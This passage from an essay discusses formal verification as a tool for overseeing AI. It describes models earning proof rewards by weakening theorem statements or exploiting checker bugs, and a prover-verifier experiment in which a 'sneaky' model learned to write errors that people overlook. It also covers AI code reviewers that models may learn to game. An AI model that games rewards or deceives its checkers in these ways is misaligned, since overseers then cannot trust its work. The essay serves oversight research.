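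|---|---|---|
| Write many programs that never read outside their own memory | One short definition, once | Very large |
| Implement a published security standard | One specification per standard, which experts can share | Large |
| Write software for one company's own rules | A new specification for each company, and again whenever the rules change | Often small |
| Give advice that does no harm | A definition of harm and a model of everyone the advice might affect | None so far |

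In the last row, the statement may be longer and harder to judge than the work. A doctor can read one page of medical advice in a few minutes, but could not review a formal model of the patient's body, habits and family detailed enough to prove the advice harmless.

Reuse also carries a risk, because a mistake in a shared specification affects every program that relies on it, not just one. On balance, sharing still helps. A shared specification has more readers, while a private one for a single restaurant app may never have a second reader. A user who runs into a mistake in a shared specification can also get it corrected for everyone.

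Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that formal methods are hard to combine with "vibe coding", where people describe what they want and accept whatever code the AI writes, unless verification is fully automatic. But in a fully automatic process, the AI also writes and approves the specification, so no person decides whether it describes the right behavior, which the proof can't establish. A practical compromise is to automate the specifications of a program's internal parts, where a mistake usually makes the main proof fail, and to have a person approve the main specification. For properties that nearly everyone wants, someone other than the AI's developer could supply that specification ready-made.

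### What training on accepted proofs can reward

Companies also use proof checkers to train AI. The model attempts a proof, and if the kernel accepts it, training strengthens whatever the model did. In the 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said this feedback is much harder to "reward hack" than ordinary tests. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. A program can pass ten tests by memorizing the answers, but a proof has to cover every case.

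He is right if the statement is fixed and correct. If the model can choose or alter the statement, it can earn rewards by weakening it. This matters because researchers now want to train models to write specifications, and they lack a reliable training signal for this that is easy to obtain. *AuXSpec* (2026) explains that code can be rewarded by running it on test cases, but that test cases don't give a similarly easy reward for specifications in Lean. *Re:Form* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate specifications with less human labelling.

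Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a training loop that illustrates the danger. One model translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements and another tries to prove them. If a statement can be proved and helps to prove other statements as its informal counterpart does, the loop treats the translation as correct and trains on it. Provability alone would favour statements that are too weak. The second condition removes many of those, since a lemma that is too weak won't help prove the next step. But it can't catch a weak translation of a final theorem, which nothing else depends on and which is usually the one people care about.

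A model that stumbled on a flaw in the checker during training would also be rewarded, just as it would be for an honest proof, and might get better at producing work that only looks right. In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof of a seemingly significant result would pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone found that it was misstated or exploited a bug.

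Developers can lower these risks by settling the theorem statements before training starts, checking proofs with several up-to-date kernels, and having people read a sample of the accepted proofs, particularly the surprisingly short ones. But these measures don't teach a model to describe its theorems accurately. A reward for accepted proofs is the same whether the accompanying summary is accurate or exaggerated, so honesty about the result needs separate training and testing.

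### Oversight by readable explanation

Overseers can train AI to explain its work so that people can check it, instead of asking it for proofs. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained two kinds of model against each other on school mathematics problems. A "prover" wrote solutions, and a smaller, weaker "verifier" judged whether they were correct. In some rounds the prover had to be helpful and give a correct solution that the verifier would accept, and in others it had to be sneaky and get a wrong solution accepted.

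During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time, who had no part in the training, became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. By practicing against the verifier, the sneaky prover had also learned to write errors that people overlook. A readable explanation therefore helps most when its author means to help, whereas a kernel applies the same rules to both provers.

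*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes later work at OpenAI on an AI reviewer that comments on code. The paper presents the reviewer as one safeguard among several, along with monitoring of a model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI ran the reviewer on all of its internal code changes, and 80% of the reactions it received were positive. In her talk about the system, Trębacz warned that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game it.

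Livshits objects to using one fallible AI to check another. Such a reviewer may catch most security bugs, but an attacker needs only one that it missed and can keep searching for longer than the reviewer did. For the properties it covers, a proof is clearly better against such an attacker. But an AI reviewer doesn't need a specification. It can notice that a program deletes somebody's photographs even if nobody thought to write a rule against that, so it offers some protection where the fourth premise fails.

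Even with proofs, people need readable explanations, since most will learn what a theorem says from an AI's summary. But the explanation only has to convey the statement, because the proof justifies it. Proofs could also help train AIs to write better explanations. A developer could show a separate model the summary of `splitBill_fair`, without the Lean code, and ask whether the theorem allows shares of 100, 0 and 0. Lean can work out the right answer by evaluating `Fair`. Rewarding summaries that lead the model to the right answer would favour those that tell people what a theorem permits. This would work only for the questions somebody thought to ask, so a summary could still leave out how the theorem treats a guest who ordered nothing if no question covered that case.
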